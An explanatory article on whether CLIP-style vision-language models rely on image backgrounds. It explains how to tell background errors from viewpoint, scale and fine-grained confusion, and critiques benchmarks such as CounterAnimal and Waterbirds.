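# Does CLIP rely on image backgrounds? Telling background errors from viewpoint, scale and fine-grained errors

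## How CLIP labels an image, and the four failures to tell apart

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. Developers use CLIP and successors such as Google's SigLIP 2 to sort photographs into categories the models weren't specifically trained to recognize.

The standard explanation for CLIP's mistakes is that it relies on spurious correlations, which are associations in the training data that help predict a label but do not define it. For example, photographs of polar bears usually contain snow, so a model trained on them can learn to associate snow with the label "polar bear". If CLIP relies on the snow, it may mislabel a polar bear on a lawn. But that bear may also have its back to the camera or be far away, or the list of possible labels may include "Samoyed", a fluffy white dog.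 Any of these can cause a wrong label even if the background has no effect.

### From photograph to label

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a photograph into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on about 400 million pairs of images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. The announcement of the model, OpenAI's *CLIP*, describes the training task as picking out which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets was paired with a given image. The encoders get better at this by giving each image an embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other images' captions.

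CLIP's training task doesn't separate an object from its surroundings. If captions about sharks mostly come with pictures full of blue water, the water helps match a picture to its caption, so training reinforces the use of water as a cue. SigLIP 2 is trained to judge independently whether each image-text pair matches, but that task doesn't separate the shark from the water either.

To label a photograph, the user writes down the candidate classes and puts each name into a short phrase, or prompt, such as "a photo of a zebra". The text encoder embeds the prompts and the image encoder embeds the photograph. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and each prompt, a number that depends only on the angle between two embeddings and reaches 1 when they point the same way. Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, gives the rule in one line, which in plain notation reads:

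label = the class *i* for which cos(image embedding, text embedding of prompt *i*) is highest

This is zero-shot classification: the class names do all the work that labelled training examples would do in an ordinary classifier.

The rule has no option for "none of these". If the list contains only "zebra" and "horse", CLIP will label a picture of a teapot as one of the two. The label therefore depends on the list as well as the picture, sometimes strongly. In one of OpenAI's own checks, the list combined race labels with a few terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and CLIP assigned one of those few terms to about 32.3% of the images of people aged 20 or under. When the testers added the class "child" and kept the same images and encoders, the figure dropped to about 8.7%.

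The wording of the prompt also affects the label, and OpenAI admits that finding a good prompt can take trial and error. This is partly because image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, so photographs of a class do not cluster around the embedding of its name. Zeng gives this as a known reason why a class name makes a poor prototype for the class. Some wrong labels may therefore come more from the name than from anything in the photograph.

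Many CLIP models use a vision transformer as their image encoder, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The encoder cuts the image into fixed-size squares called patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The encoder then adds one extra entry, the CLS token (for "class"), which doesn't correspond to any place in the image. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each entry with information from the others, and the final state of the CLS token represents the whole image. This structure matters later, when the task is to find which part of an image produced a label.

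The score therefore depends on the information the CLS token gathers, and an investigator can block it from gathering any from chosen patches and measure how far the score falls. In the grid, a zebra that fits in a 64-by-64-pixel square fills about 16 patches, which leaves about 180 for the savanna.

### Naming a failure by its repair

Suppose the label is wrong. A practical way to name the fault is to ask which single change would have made the label right.

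A background failure is a wrong label that a different background would correct, with the object's pixels, size and position unchanged. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows a likely case from ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. CLIP answered "croquet ball", and the evidence for that answer lay in a grassy field.

A viewpoint failure is an error that CLIP would not make if the same object, at the same size and in the same place, were photographed from a more usual angle. An unusual pose causes similar errors because it also changes the object's outline, and in practice the two are hard to separate. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that pose explains some errors on flamingos that were attributed to unusual backgrounds in an earlier benchmark.

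A failure is one of scale if enlarging the object in the frame would be enough to correct the label. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), which studies CLIP's bias towards the centre of an image, gives a reason to expect such failures. It breaks image embeddings down into weighted lists of concept words. In its examples, large, central objects dominate these lists, while smaller or off-centre ones can drop out. If an object is missing from the embedding, its name has nothing to match. The examples don't show how often this happens. Scale is also hard to correct on its own, because enlarging an object pushes some of the background out of the frame.

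Fine-grained confusion differs from the other three failures because it can be fixed without changing the photograph. CLIP chooses a class that looks like the true one, and would have answered correctly if that class had not been on the list of labels. Agarwal and colleagues found a chimpanzee that CLIP labelled a siamang, a black-furred gibbon, with the evidence for that label on the animal's face. CLIP labelled a jaguar a cheetah in the same way. OpenAI had warned from the start that zero-shot CLIP did poorly, compared with models built for the task, at telling apart car models, aircraft variants or flower species. The two classes must look similar for an error to count as fine-grained, because removing enough wrong names from the list would correct any error.

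These four failures do not cover every error. *From What to How* (2025) traced CLIP's confident predictions on ImageNet classes to components inside the model and found more than 220 failure cases. Some were spurious visual correlations, but others came from ambiguous names ("crane" is a bird and a machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", or text in the image. CLIP can also label a second object in the image, such as a squirrel in a photograph that ImageNet labels as something else. Sorting errors therefore requires a fifth category for the rest, or these cases will end up in whichever of the four is defined most loosely.

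CLIP can also rely on the background and still label a photograph correctly, which a count of errors will miss. Agarwal and colleagues found a photograph of a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along fast streams, that CLIP labelled correctly because of the water around it. Background reliance is the degree to which the label, or the score behind it, changes when only the background changes. A background failure is an error that this reliance causes when the background suggests the wrong label.

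### The margin

The margin gives more detail than whether a label is right or wrong. It is the image's similarity to the true class name minus its highest similarity to any other class name, so the label is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

A little algebra shows where the background enters. Write *z* for the image embedding, *t* for the text embedding of the true name and *r* for that of the strongest rival, all with length one. Cosine similarity is then a simple dot product, and

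margin = *z*·*t* − *z*·*r* = *z*·(*t* − *r*)

Now suppose that the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of an object vector *o* and a background vector *b*, an approximation that Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found to hold fairly well for CLIP and better for SigLIP 2. Then

margin ≈ *o*·(*t* − *r*) + *b*·(*t* − *r*)

The first term is the object part and the second is the background part. (Rescaling the sum to length one multiplies both terms by the same positive number, which doesn't change the sign.) Each part compares two names, so the background matters when it suits one name better than the other. Savanna may have a large effect on the embedding but contribute almost nothing to the choice between "zebra" and "lion", because it suits both.

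Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, use a similar split. They trace the gap between one class and its runner-up to individual attention heads (the units within each layer that carry information between patches). They then write the total as a class part plus or minus a background part. The background part is added when CLIP associates the background with the class and subtracted when it does not. For a waterbird photographed on land it is subtracted, so CLIP gets the bird right only if the class part is larger. Yeo and colleagues assume this split, and they also report a separate component that encodes the association between class and background, which a plain sum leaves out. The margin formula is therefore an approximation, though good enough to reason with.

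In this invented example of how the parts combine, a jaguar stands on open grassland, which suits zebras and cheetahs better than jaguars. The background part is −0.01 whether the rival is zebra or cheetah. Only the jaguar's size in the frame and the list of names change.

| Photograph and list of names | Object part | Background part | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jaguar, strongest rival "zebra" | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.03 | right |
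| Large jaguar, "cheetah" added to the list | +0.005 | −0.01 | −0.005 | wrong |
| Small jaguar, strongest rival "zebra" | +0.008 | −0.01 | −0.002 | wrong |
| Small jaguar, "cheetah" added to the list | +0.001 | −0.01 | −0.009 | wrong |

When the jaguar is large, CLIP labels it correctly despite the grass because it looks so little like a zebra. Adding "cheetah" to the list shrinks the object part of the margin to +0.005, too little to outweigh the same grass. This error is fine-grained confusion by the definition above, since deleting "cheetah" restores the right label. It is also a background failure, since a neutral background would contribute zero, leaving a margin of +0.005 and the right label. The small jaguar with no "cheetah" on the list is ambiguous in the same way, since either enlarging the animal or replacing the grass corrects the label.

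For the small jaguar with the cheetah on the list, deleting "cheetah" brings the margin to −0.002 and enlarging the jaguar brings it to −0.005, so CLIP is still wrong after either change alone. Making both changes brings the margin to +0.03. A neutral background is enough by itself, but only just, at +0.001. Someone who tried one change at a time and looked only at the label would therefore blame only the background, even though the grass lowers the margin by exactly as much here as in the photograph that CLIP labelled correctly. The margins show that the animal's size and the similar rival used up nearly all of the +0.04 the model had to spare.

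If the jaguar were in front of a forest, the background part would be positive. A background part of +0.01 would make the label correct even if the object part were −0.005, meaning that the animal alone looks slightly more like a cheetah. The water ouzel is a case like this, because CLIP labels it correctly but would get it wrong if the scene changed.

The table holds the background part fixed while the jaguar shrinks. In a real photograph, a smaller animal leaves more patches to the grass, so the background part probably grows as the object part fades. Measurements on edited images fit this. Agarwal and colleagues counted background-driven errors, meaning wrong labels whose evidence an attribution method (a way to score how much each image region contributed) places mainly outside the foreground objects. These errors nearly doubled when the object was smaller. Part of what looks like background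 reliance is therefore an effect of scale, and it is reasonable to describe it as either.

The causes overlap in the photographs themselves. *ImageNet-X* (2022) had human annotators mark how ImageNet pictures vary within a class. Of the 50,000 validation images, they marked pose in 39,862 and background in 35,467, so at least 25,000 images must carry both marks. Counting only the top factor for each image reduces pose to 15,031 and background to 14,743. Any scheme that allows only one cause per image will discard information on that scale, and which cause it keeps depends on the rule for choosing.

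Telling the four failures apart matters because their proposed remedies differ. For background reliance, Agarwal and colleagues recommend training data that shows objects away from their usual settings. For scale errors, they suggest combining image features at several resolutions, and for viewpoint errors, a form of attention that handles changes of angle better. For confusion between similar classes, they suggest more detailed text descriptions and closer attention to an object's parts. The paper does not test these remedies, and it is not known which would help most.

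Wrongly blaming the background for an error can lead to a fix that barely helps. CounterAnimals divides animal photographs into those with common backgrounds and those with unusual ones, and CLIP models score lower on the unusual ones. If the background caused that gap, isolating the animal from its surroundings should close most of it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tried this with two large CLIP models, and the gap barely moved, staying at around 10% for one and 6% for the other. Imperfect isolation could account for some of that. The paper interprets the result to mean that reliance on the background cannot fully explain the gap for these models. If so, the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways that affect CLIP's scores.

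## Comparing accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

That gap comes from CounterAnimal, the best-known test for background reliance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced the dataset in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* to measure how far CLIP's accuracy falls when animals appear in unusual surroundings. The photographs are real and unedited, so testing a new model only requires running it on two folders of pictures for each animal and comparing the scores. The meaning of the difference depends on how Wang and colleagues chose the pictures for each folder.

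### Choosing the photographs

They took animal names from ImageNet's classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They removed by hand photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, or that fitted more than one class. They also removed photographs in which the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the frame. Each remaining photograph got one background label from a short list that included water, snow, grass, sky, tree and road.

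Wang and colleagues then ran one CLIP model on the photographs. It was a ViT-B/32, a base-sized vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs. The model chose among all 1,000 ImageNet names, using the prompt "A photo of" followed by the name. For each animal, they labeled the photographs on the background with the highest accuracy "easy" and those on the background with the lowest accuracy "hard". They kept an animal only if changing the background changed the model's accuracy by more than 5%. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

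The groups are therefore based on the model's accuracy, not on how common each background is. To check whether the model is more accurate on more common backgrounds, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger collection, for the 100 images closest to each class name and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for most animals. For polar bears, they counted 17 images with snow and one with grass. Some counts are too small to support a conclusion (one flamingo on water, none against the sky), and a few show the opposite pattern. Arctic foxes appeared on snow, their easy background, in 23 images and on grass in 26.

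### How far accuracy falls

The model used to select the groups was 97.62% accurate for polar bears on snow and 70.91% accurate for polar bears on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. The table gives averages over the 45 animals, counting each animal equally. Wang and colleagues report the accuracies and drops, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

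| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, which selected the groups | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 | 3.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 | 2.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 | 2.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.77 | 80.55 | 10.22 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 | 2.3 |
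| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 | 1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 | 1.9 |

The last column uses odds because drops in percentage points are hard to compare between models of different accuracy. The odds of a correct label are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A fall from 90% to 80% takes the odds from 9 to 4, and a fall from 60% to 40% takes them from 1.5 to 0.67. Both divide the odds by 2.25, even though the second drop is twice as large in points. The odds fall by almost the same factor for the two ViT-L/14 models. Most of the apparent advantage of the one trained on DFN-2B, a heavily filtered dataset, comes from its higher accuracy on familiar backgrounds.

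The size of the drop also depends on how the results are averaged. When every photograph counts equally, instead of every animal, ResNet-50's drop grows from 15.37 to 20.54 points, while the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 grows only from 15.10 to 16.04.

The paper's Appendix F has the correct figures for comparing CLIP with LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which connect a CLIP-style image encoder to a language model. These models are slow to run, so Wang and colleagues gave them 20 candidate names per animal instead of 1,000, choosing the names that most confused the CLIP model used to select the photographs. A table in the main text is meant to compare all the models on 20 names, but its CLIP rows repeat the 1,000-name figures. With 20 names, the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is 14.26 points, not 15.10. MiniGPT-4 drops by 8.26 points and LLaVA-1.5 by 9.97, but they label only 47.99% and 40.06% of the easy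 photographs correctly. Such low accuracy on easy photographs means they have other problems, so their smaller drops are weak evidence that they rely less on backgrounds.

### The effective-robustness argument

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models in general have learned spurious correlations between animals and backgrounds, and they offer a theorem to explain why. They also conclude that ImageNet-trained models are more robust to the correlations in CounterAnimal. On their project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, they write that the drops in accuracy "quantify the reliance of models on spurious features". *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering image representations, also cites the drop as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

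The comparison with ImageNet models uses a measure called effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020. More accurate models usually do better on unusual photographs as well, so effective robustness measures whether a model does better on them than its ordinary accuracy would predict. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) sets out the calculation. An analyst takes a set of reference models and converts each accuracy *a* to a logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is the logarithm of the odds. The analyst then fits a straight line that predicts accuracy on the unusual photographs from accuracy on the ordinary ones. For a new model,

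effective robustness = its accuracy on unusual photographs − the accuracy that the line predicts

A positive value means that the model lies above the line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out that such a model can still be inaccurate, so someone who needs a model for animals in odd places should also look at its accuracy on the hard group.

CLIP had previously done well on this measure. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested two CLIP models on seven test sets related to ImageNet and found both robust on all of them. Wang and colleagues object that researchers had designed such sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. In CounterAnimal, the easy group replaces the ordinary photographs and the hard group replaces the unusual ones. Wang and colleagues fit one trend line to the CLIP models and another to the ImageNet models, and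 find that the ImageNet models are more robust.

Pairs of models with similar easy accuracy show the size of this advantage. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 both score about 85% on the easy photographs, but the ImageNet model is 4.7 points better on the hard ones. A CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on another filtered dataset, DataComp-1B, scores 89.29% on the easy photographs, close to ConvNeXt-L's score, but is 1.6 points worse on the hard ones. These differences are much smaller than the models' drops in accuracy from the easy to the hard photographs.

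Effective robustness also depends on which photographs count as ordinary. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, based the prediction on several ordinary test sets instead of one and found that zero-shot CLIP no longer had an advantage. CounterAnimal may be biased the other way, against CLIP. Its "ordinary" photographs are those on which a CLIP model did best, which probably inflates the scores of similar CLIP models. The line then predicts higher accuracy on the hard group for these models, and they look less robust when they fall short of it.

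### How the selection affects the gap

Comparing the best and worst of several backgrounds produces a gap in accuracy even if the background has no effect. If a model labels 70% of otters correctly on any background and is tested on five backgrounds with 100 photographs each, the five measured accuracies will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. On average, the highest will be about 11 points above the lowest, which is enough to pass CounterAnimal's 5% threshold. The simplest remedy is to choose the best and worst backgrounds using half of the photographs and measure the gap on the other half.

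Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to select the groups, and called the result CounterAnimal-I. ResNet-50's accuracy drop rose from 15.37 points on the original groups to 27.74 on the new ones, while the drop of the CLIP model that had selected the original groups fell from 30.18 to 19.71. Each model's drop was therefore at least 10 points larger on the groups it had selected.

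The ranking of the two families also changed. On CounterAnimal-I, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 falls from 81.67% to 67.55%, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 falls from 82.35% to 59.46%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn different spurious correlations from different training data, and some of the backgrounds did change. For ostriches, the hard background is water in the original dataset and rock in the new one. Their explanation may be right, but selection alone would shift the results in the same direction. Either way, CounterAnimal can't settle whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do, because the answer depends on which model was used to select the groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is biased towards CLIP, since they built it to find CLIP's weaknesses.

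Smaller changes also reduce the gap. When Wang and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of 80 prompts instead of using one, the selecting model's drop shrank from 30.18 to 23.46 points. The drop of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which had no part in the selection, shrank by half as much. Wang and colleagues infer that their groups overfit the prompt more than the model. For some animals, the gap reverses with a different model. The selecting model correctly labelled 84.47% of beavers in water and 67.00% of those on grass, while a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data scored 75.73% in water and 85.00% on grass.

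Still, the quirks of one model can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 differs from the selecting model in size, patch size and training data, yet its accuracy drops by 15.10 points, and accuracy falls for all the CLIP models in the main results. The hard groups are therefore difficult for CLIP models in general. The backgrounds could be the reason, but the hard groups could also happen to contain more awkward photographs, which would be difficult for every model.

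### Other reasons the hard photographs may be harder

The curators' filters excluded the worst cases of occlusion and small size, but did not make the two groups equal in these respects. For example, an animal passed whether it filled 55% or 95% of the frame.

The curators did not filter by pose, which often changes with the background. For six of the 45 animals, including the flamingo, pelican and vulture, one of the two backgrounds is sky. A bird photographed against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, often above the camera. On water or in a tree, it is more likely to be floating, standing or perched. For dung beetles, the two backgrounds are the ground and somebody's hand.

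In some classes, the animal itself looks different between backgrounds. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer, so many of those on grass are probably not white. The selecting model's accuracy on arctic foxes falls from 67.48% on snow to 26.05% on grass. ImageNet's full name for the class is "Arctic fox, white fox, Alopex lagopus", so a brown fox is a poor match whatever the background.

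The same problem can affect other uses of the photographs. Zaazou and Thomas use CounterAnimal to train classifiers on pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens. Each animal appears on only one background in training, and on the other animal's background in most of the test photographs. A classifier that relies on the background will fail this test, but so could one that recognizes ptarmigans by their white feathers.

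The ImageNet results also suggest that the hard photographs are harder for reasons other than CLIP's background reliance. ResNet-50 loses slightly more points than OpenAI's ViT-L/14, although it was trained entirely differently and wasn't used to choose the groups. But ImageNet's polar bears also tend to appear with snow, so ResNet-50 may rely on backgrounds too. Subtracting its drop from CLIP's would therefore not isolate CLIP's background reliance, and the resulting estimate could be too low. The estimate could also be too high, because ImageNet models learned from labelled examples of exactly these 1,000 classes and may lose less accuracy when the animal is in an awkward pose.

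Removing the background gives a more direct estimate of its effect. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* placed each animal on grey and enlarged it to fill the frame. This shrank the accuracy gap from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but barely changed it for two other large CLIP models. The 6.5-point drop could come from removing the background or from the enlargement, which evens out differences in how large the animals appear. The paper roughly estimates that the easy photographs are 8 to 10 points easier for reasons other than background. Agarwal and colleagues used attribution instead, and also found that background-driven errors were only a small part of the total in both groups.

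OpenAI's ViT-L/14 ranks the correct name among its five best guesses for 96.12% of the easy photographs and 93.19% of the hard ones, a difference of only 2.93 points. For most of the hard photographs it gets wrong, the correct name is therefore ranked second to fifth. A small drop in the correct name's score relative to the other names may be enough to cause such an error, and grass, an awkward pose or a brown coat could each cause that drop.

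### Why accuracy cannot identify the cause

Two hypothetical classifiers are tested on 100 easy photographs with snow and 100 hard photographs with grass. The animal is in an awkward pose in 20 of the snow photographs and 40 of the grass ones. The background-sensitive classifier labels 80% of animals correctly on snow and 60% on grass, whatever their pose. The pose-sensitive classifier labels only the animals in ordinary poses correctly, whatever the background, so it also scores 80% on snow and 60% on grass.

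| Photographs | Background-sensitive classifier | Pose-sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy group: snow, 20 awkward poses | 80% | 80% |
| Hard group: grass, 40 awkward poses | 60% | 60% |
| Hard group with the grass replaced by snow | 80% | 60% |
| Snow, ordinary poses only | 80% | 100% |
| Grass, ordinary poses only | 60% | 100% |

A test like CounterAnimal provides only the first two rows, which are identical across the classifiers. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would make both figures more precise but would not distinguish the classifiers. Replacing the grass with snow does distinguish them. Comparing only the ordinary poses also works and needs no image editing, but it requires a record of the pose in each photograph.

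Real models are probably sensitive to both, and the effects can cancel out. If the hard photographs showed the animals in clearer poses, a model that relied heavily on backgrounds could have no drop in accuracy. The size of the drop therefore doesn't prove whether a model relies on the background.

### A fairer comparison with natural photographs

In a fairer test, researchers would choose the backgrounds before running any model, for example by counting how often each one appears with the animal in the training data. They would then match the two groups of photographs on the other factors that affect accuracy, or at least record those factors so that analysts can adjust for them.

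Object size is the easiest to measure, as the share of the frame the animal covers. If the hard group contains smaller animals, the analyst can compare photographs in which the animals cover a similar share of the frame. Pose needs a few categories that suit the animal, such as flying, standing and swimming for birds, along with the side that faces the camera. For occlusion, the analyst should record how much of the body is hidden and which parts, since a hidden head probably matters more than a hidden leg.

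Photos on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds can differ in how many classes resemble the animal, even though the list of class names stays the same. A white Arctic fox looks like few other ImageNet classes, but a brown one can be mistaken for a red fox, a grey fox or a coyote. For each photo, the analyst can record how many class names score close to the true one, which wrong name scores highest, and the margin between that name's score and the true one's. These measurements would show whether grass lowers the score of every Arctic fox or mainly appears in photos of brown ones.

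With these records, the analyst can compare accuracy on snow and grass among foxes of similar size, pose, visibility and coat. If accuracy still differs, the background becomes a more likely cause. But CounterAnimal has an average of only about 130 hard photographs per animal, and dividing them by three sizes and three poses would leave about 15 in each group, too few for a precise estimate. Matching also accounts only for recorded factors, and a coat that changes with the seasons is easy to overlook.

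## Changing the background and keeping the object

Editing photographs can rule out differences that nobody recorded, which matching them can't. If an investigator edits one photograph of a brown fox to make two versions, one on snow and one on grass, the fox has the same coat, pose and size in both. The versions are a counterfactual pair, meaning two images that should differ in only one factor, here the background. If CLIP's label or margin changes between them, the background caused the change, as long as the edit altered nothing else. Much of the work in this kind of test goes into making sure that it didn't.

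### How to make a pair

The first step is to segment the object, which means marking its pixels. A mask that is too tight cuts off parts such as beaks and tails, while a loose one leaves a rim of the old background around the object. Zaazou and Thomas trained CLIP on birds pasted onto random scenes. When they cut the birds out with rectangular boxes instead of along their outlines, part of the old scene came with them, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background fell from 91.6% to 82.5%.

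The investigator should choose the backgrounds before running CLIP, to avoid the selection problem in CounterAnimal. Some should be familiar for the class and some unfamiliar, and none should contain an object on the list of labels. If CLIP labels a slug in a living room "studio couch", the label may refer to a couch in the picture. Several scenes of each kind are better than one, because each scene has its own quirks. Zaazou and Thomas averaged the embeddings of randomly chosen scenes and found that the variance of the average was inversely proportional to the number of scenes, so ten scenes leave about a tenth of the variance of one.

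The investigator then places each object on each background, at the same size and in the same position. Before running CLIP, they need to check that the object is still intact in both images. They can cut it out of each finished image, put the two cut-outs on the same grey background, and see whether a second model scores them alike. They can also ask people to name the cut-outs without seeing the original backgrounds. After discarding the pairs that fail, the investigator runs CLIP on both images with the same names and prompts, and compares the label and the margin within each pair.

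### Blanking, pasting and generating

The simplest edit removes the background without adding a new scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which studies how recognition declines as scenes become less related to the object, fills the background of its object-only images with black, white or 1/f noise. This noise is a random pattern in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones, roughly as in natural photographs. Using all three fillings is sensible because a model trained on internet pictures may associate a plain white background with product photographs.

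A blank background is itself unusual and can cause errors. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an insect that a standard ImageNet classifier recognized in the original photograph and on two other backgrounds, but got wrong on plain black. Blanking also doesn't measure how often a misleading background causes errors. If accuracy falls when a savanna background is removed, the savanna was helping, but a model could lose little accuracy on black and still make many mistakes when the object is in a kitchen.

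Moayeri and colleagues (2022) built RIVAL10, a dataset of ten classes with object outlines, and added noise to either the object or the background. The more accuracy a model loses from background noise, compared with object noise, the more it depends on the background. They found that contrastively trained models, the family that includes CLIP, were less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, than other models. This measure partly reflects object size, though, because background noise covers more of the image when the object is small.

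Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a photograph of another scene keeps the background real and the object's pixels unchanged, but the result may have hard edges, light from two directions, or an object floating above the ground. Generative editing, in which a model draws the new background, can produce plausible shadows and contact with the ground, but the model may also redraw the object. It may do so unevenly, for example by drawing a good camel in the desert and a poor one in a living room. Pasting is the safer default for measuring background reliance because its faults are easier to match across the two images in a pair, provided that the investigator makes both by pasting.

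### ImageNet-9 and its built-in control

Xiao and colleagues changed the backgrounds and kept the objects in ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. Two of their seven altered versions matter most here. Mixed-Same puts each object on a background from another image of its own class, and Mixed-Rand uses a background from a randomly chosen class. Xiao and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between these two versions the BG-gap. Because both versions contain pasted objects, the BG-gap largely cancels the effect of pasting.

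The most accurate of their ImageNet-trained models scored 96.8% on the original photographs, 85.4% on Mixed-Same and 77.6% on Mixed-Rand. The BG-gap, which is the difference between the last two scores, is 7.8 points, so mismatched backgrounds account for less than half of the 19.2-point drop from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand. The model lost the other 11.4 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still came from the right class. Those points include damage from pasting as well as the loss of each object's own surroundings, such as the particular branch under a bird. Across the five ImageNet-trained models, the BG-gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points.

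Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the model answer with the background's class. An adversary could exploit this, but the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because a search through many backgrounds will turn up a bad one. Choosing the best and worst groups inflated CounterAnimal's gap for the same reason.

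All these results come from classifiers trained on ImageNet or ImageNet-9 before CLIP existed. But the design suits CLIP well because it uses only nine broad class names. Mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't count as an error, which removes most fine-grained confusion from the results.

### Waterbirds

Researchers more often test CLIP on Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a duck, or a landbird. Its creators designed the benchmark for classifiers trained on a set in which most waterbirds appear on water. Researchers test zero-shot CLIP on the 5,794 test images without using that training set. In the test images, half of each kind of bird appears on each background. Each bird appears on only one background, so the images form comparable groups rather than true pairs.

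Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested a CLIP model they had trained themselves. It recognized 80.2% of waterbirds on water and 48.1% on land, and 71.7% of landbirds on land and 38.8% on water. A version modified to locate objects better lost only 2.0 points on waterbirds when the background changed from water to land, so the birds were still recognizable on the "wrong" background. Bad pasting of the birds onto new backgrounds is therefore unlikely to explain the ordinary model's 32.1-point drop. OpenAI's CLIP showed a similar pattern.

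Most papers summarize Waterbirds results by worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. In May 2026, Zaazou and Thomas reported it for three unmodified models.

| Model | Tested by | Names on the list | Image width (pixels) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained by the testers | Ranasinghe and colleagues | 3 | 448 | 38.8% |
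| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | Zaazou and Thomas | 2 | 224 | 51.3% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-W, trained on LAION-2B | Zaazou and Thomas | 2 | 224 | 47.2% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | Zaazou and Thomas | 2 | 224 | 50.9% |

Guessing between two names would score 50%, so the newer models do about as well as chance on their worst group. The table is not reliable evidence of progress since 2022, or of how the four models rank in their reliance on backgrounds.

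Zaazou and Thomas don't say which group the LAION-trained ViT-B/16 did worst on, at 51.3%, but they report that it labelled 76% of all landbirds and 68% of all waterbirds correctly. If the worst group were landbirds on water, accuracy for landbirds on land would have to be about 101%. The worst group must therefore be waterbirds on land, and accuracy for waterbirds on water must be about 85%. Accuracy for waterbirds is thus about 33 points lower on land than on water, almost the same as the 32.1-point drop that Ranasinghe and colleagues found. The background behind a waterbird appears to affect the two models about equally, yet their worst-group accuracies are 12.5 points apart and belong to different groups.

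The prompts alone could produce this difference. If a change of wording makes every image slightly more similar to the "waterbird" prompt, accuracy rises for waterbirds and falls for landbirds on both backgrounds. The worst group may then switch from one kind of bird to the other, although the effect of the water background is the same as before. Zaazou and Thomas averaged each class name over 40 prompt templates, which smooths out some quirks of wording but doesn't make their results comparable with those from other prompts. The number of class names also matters. With three names, random guessing is 33% accurate, and CLIP may have assigned some of the misclassified landbirds to the third name instead of "waterbird".

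The names cause a more basic problem, because "waterbird" contains the word "water". Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP's embedding of a prompt with two words, such as "bird" and "swamp", is close to the sum of the two words' separate embeddings (a cosine similarity of 0.90 for ViT-B/16). If "waterbird" behaves in the same way, a lake will match it even if CLIP has learned nothing about where ducks live. A tester could reduce this effect by listing species, such as "mallard", and then counting any duck or gull as a waterbird.

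Two checkpoints (the saved weights of trained models) with the same architecture may have learned from different captions, and the models in the table also differ in architecture and input image size. ConvNeXt-W is slightly more accurate than the LAION-trained ViT-B/16 over all the test images, at 75.3% against 74.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is lower.

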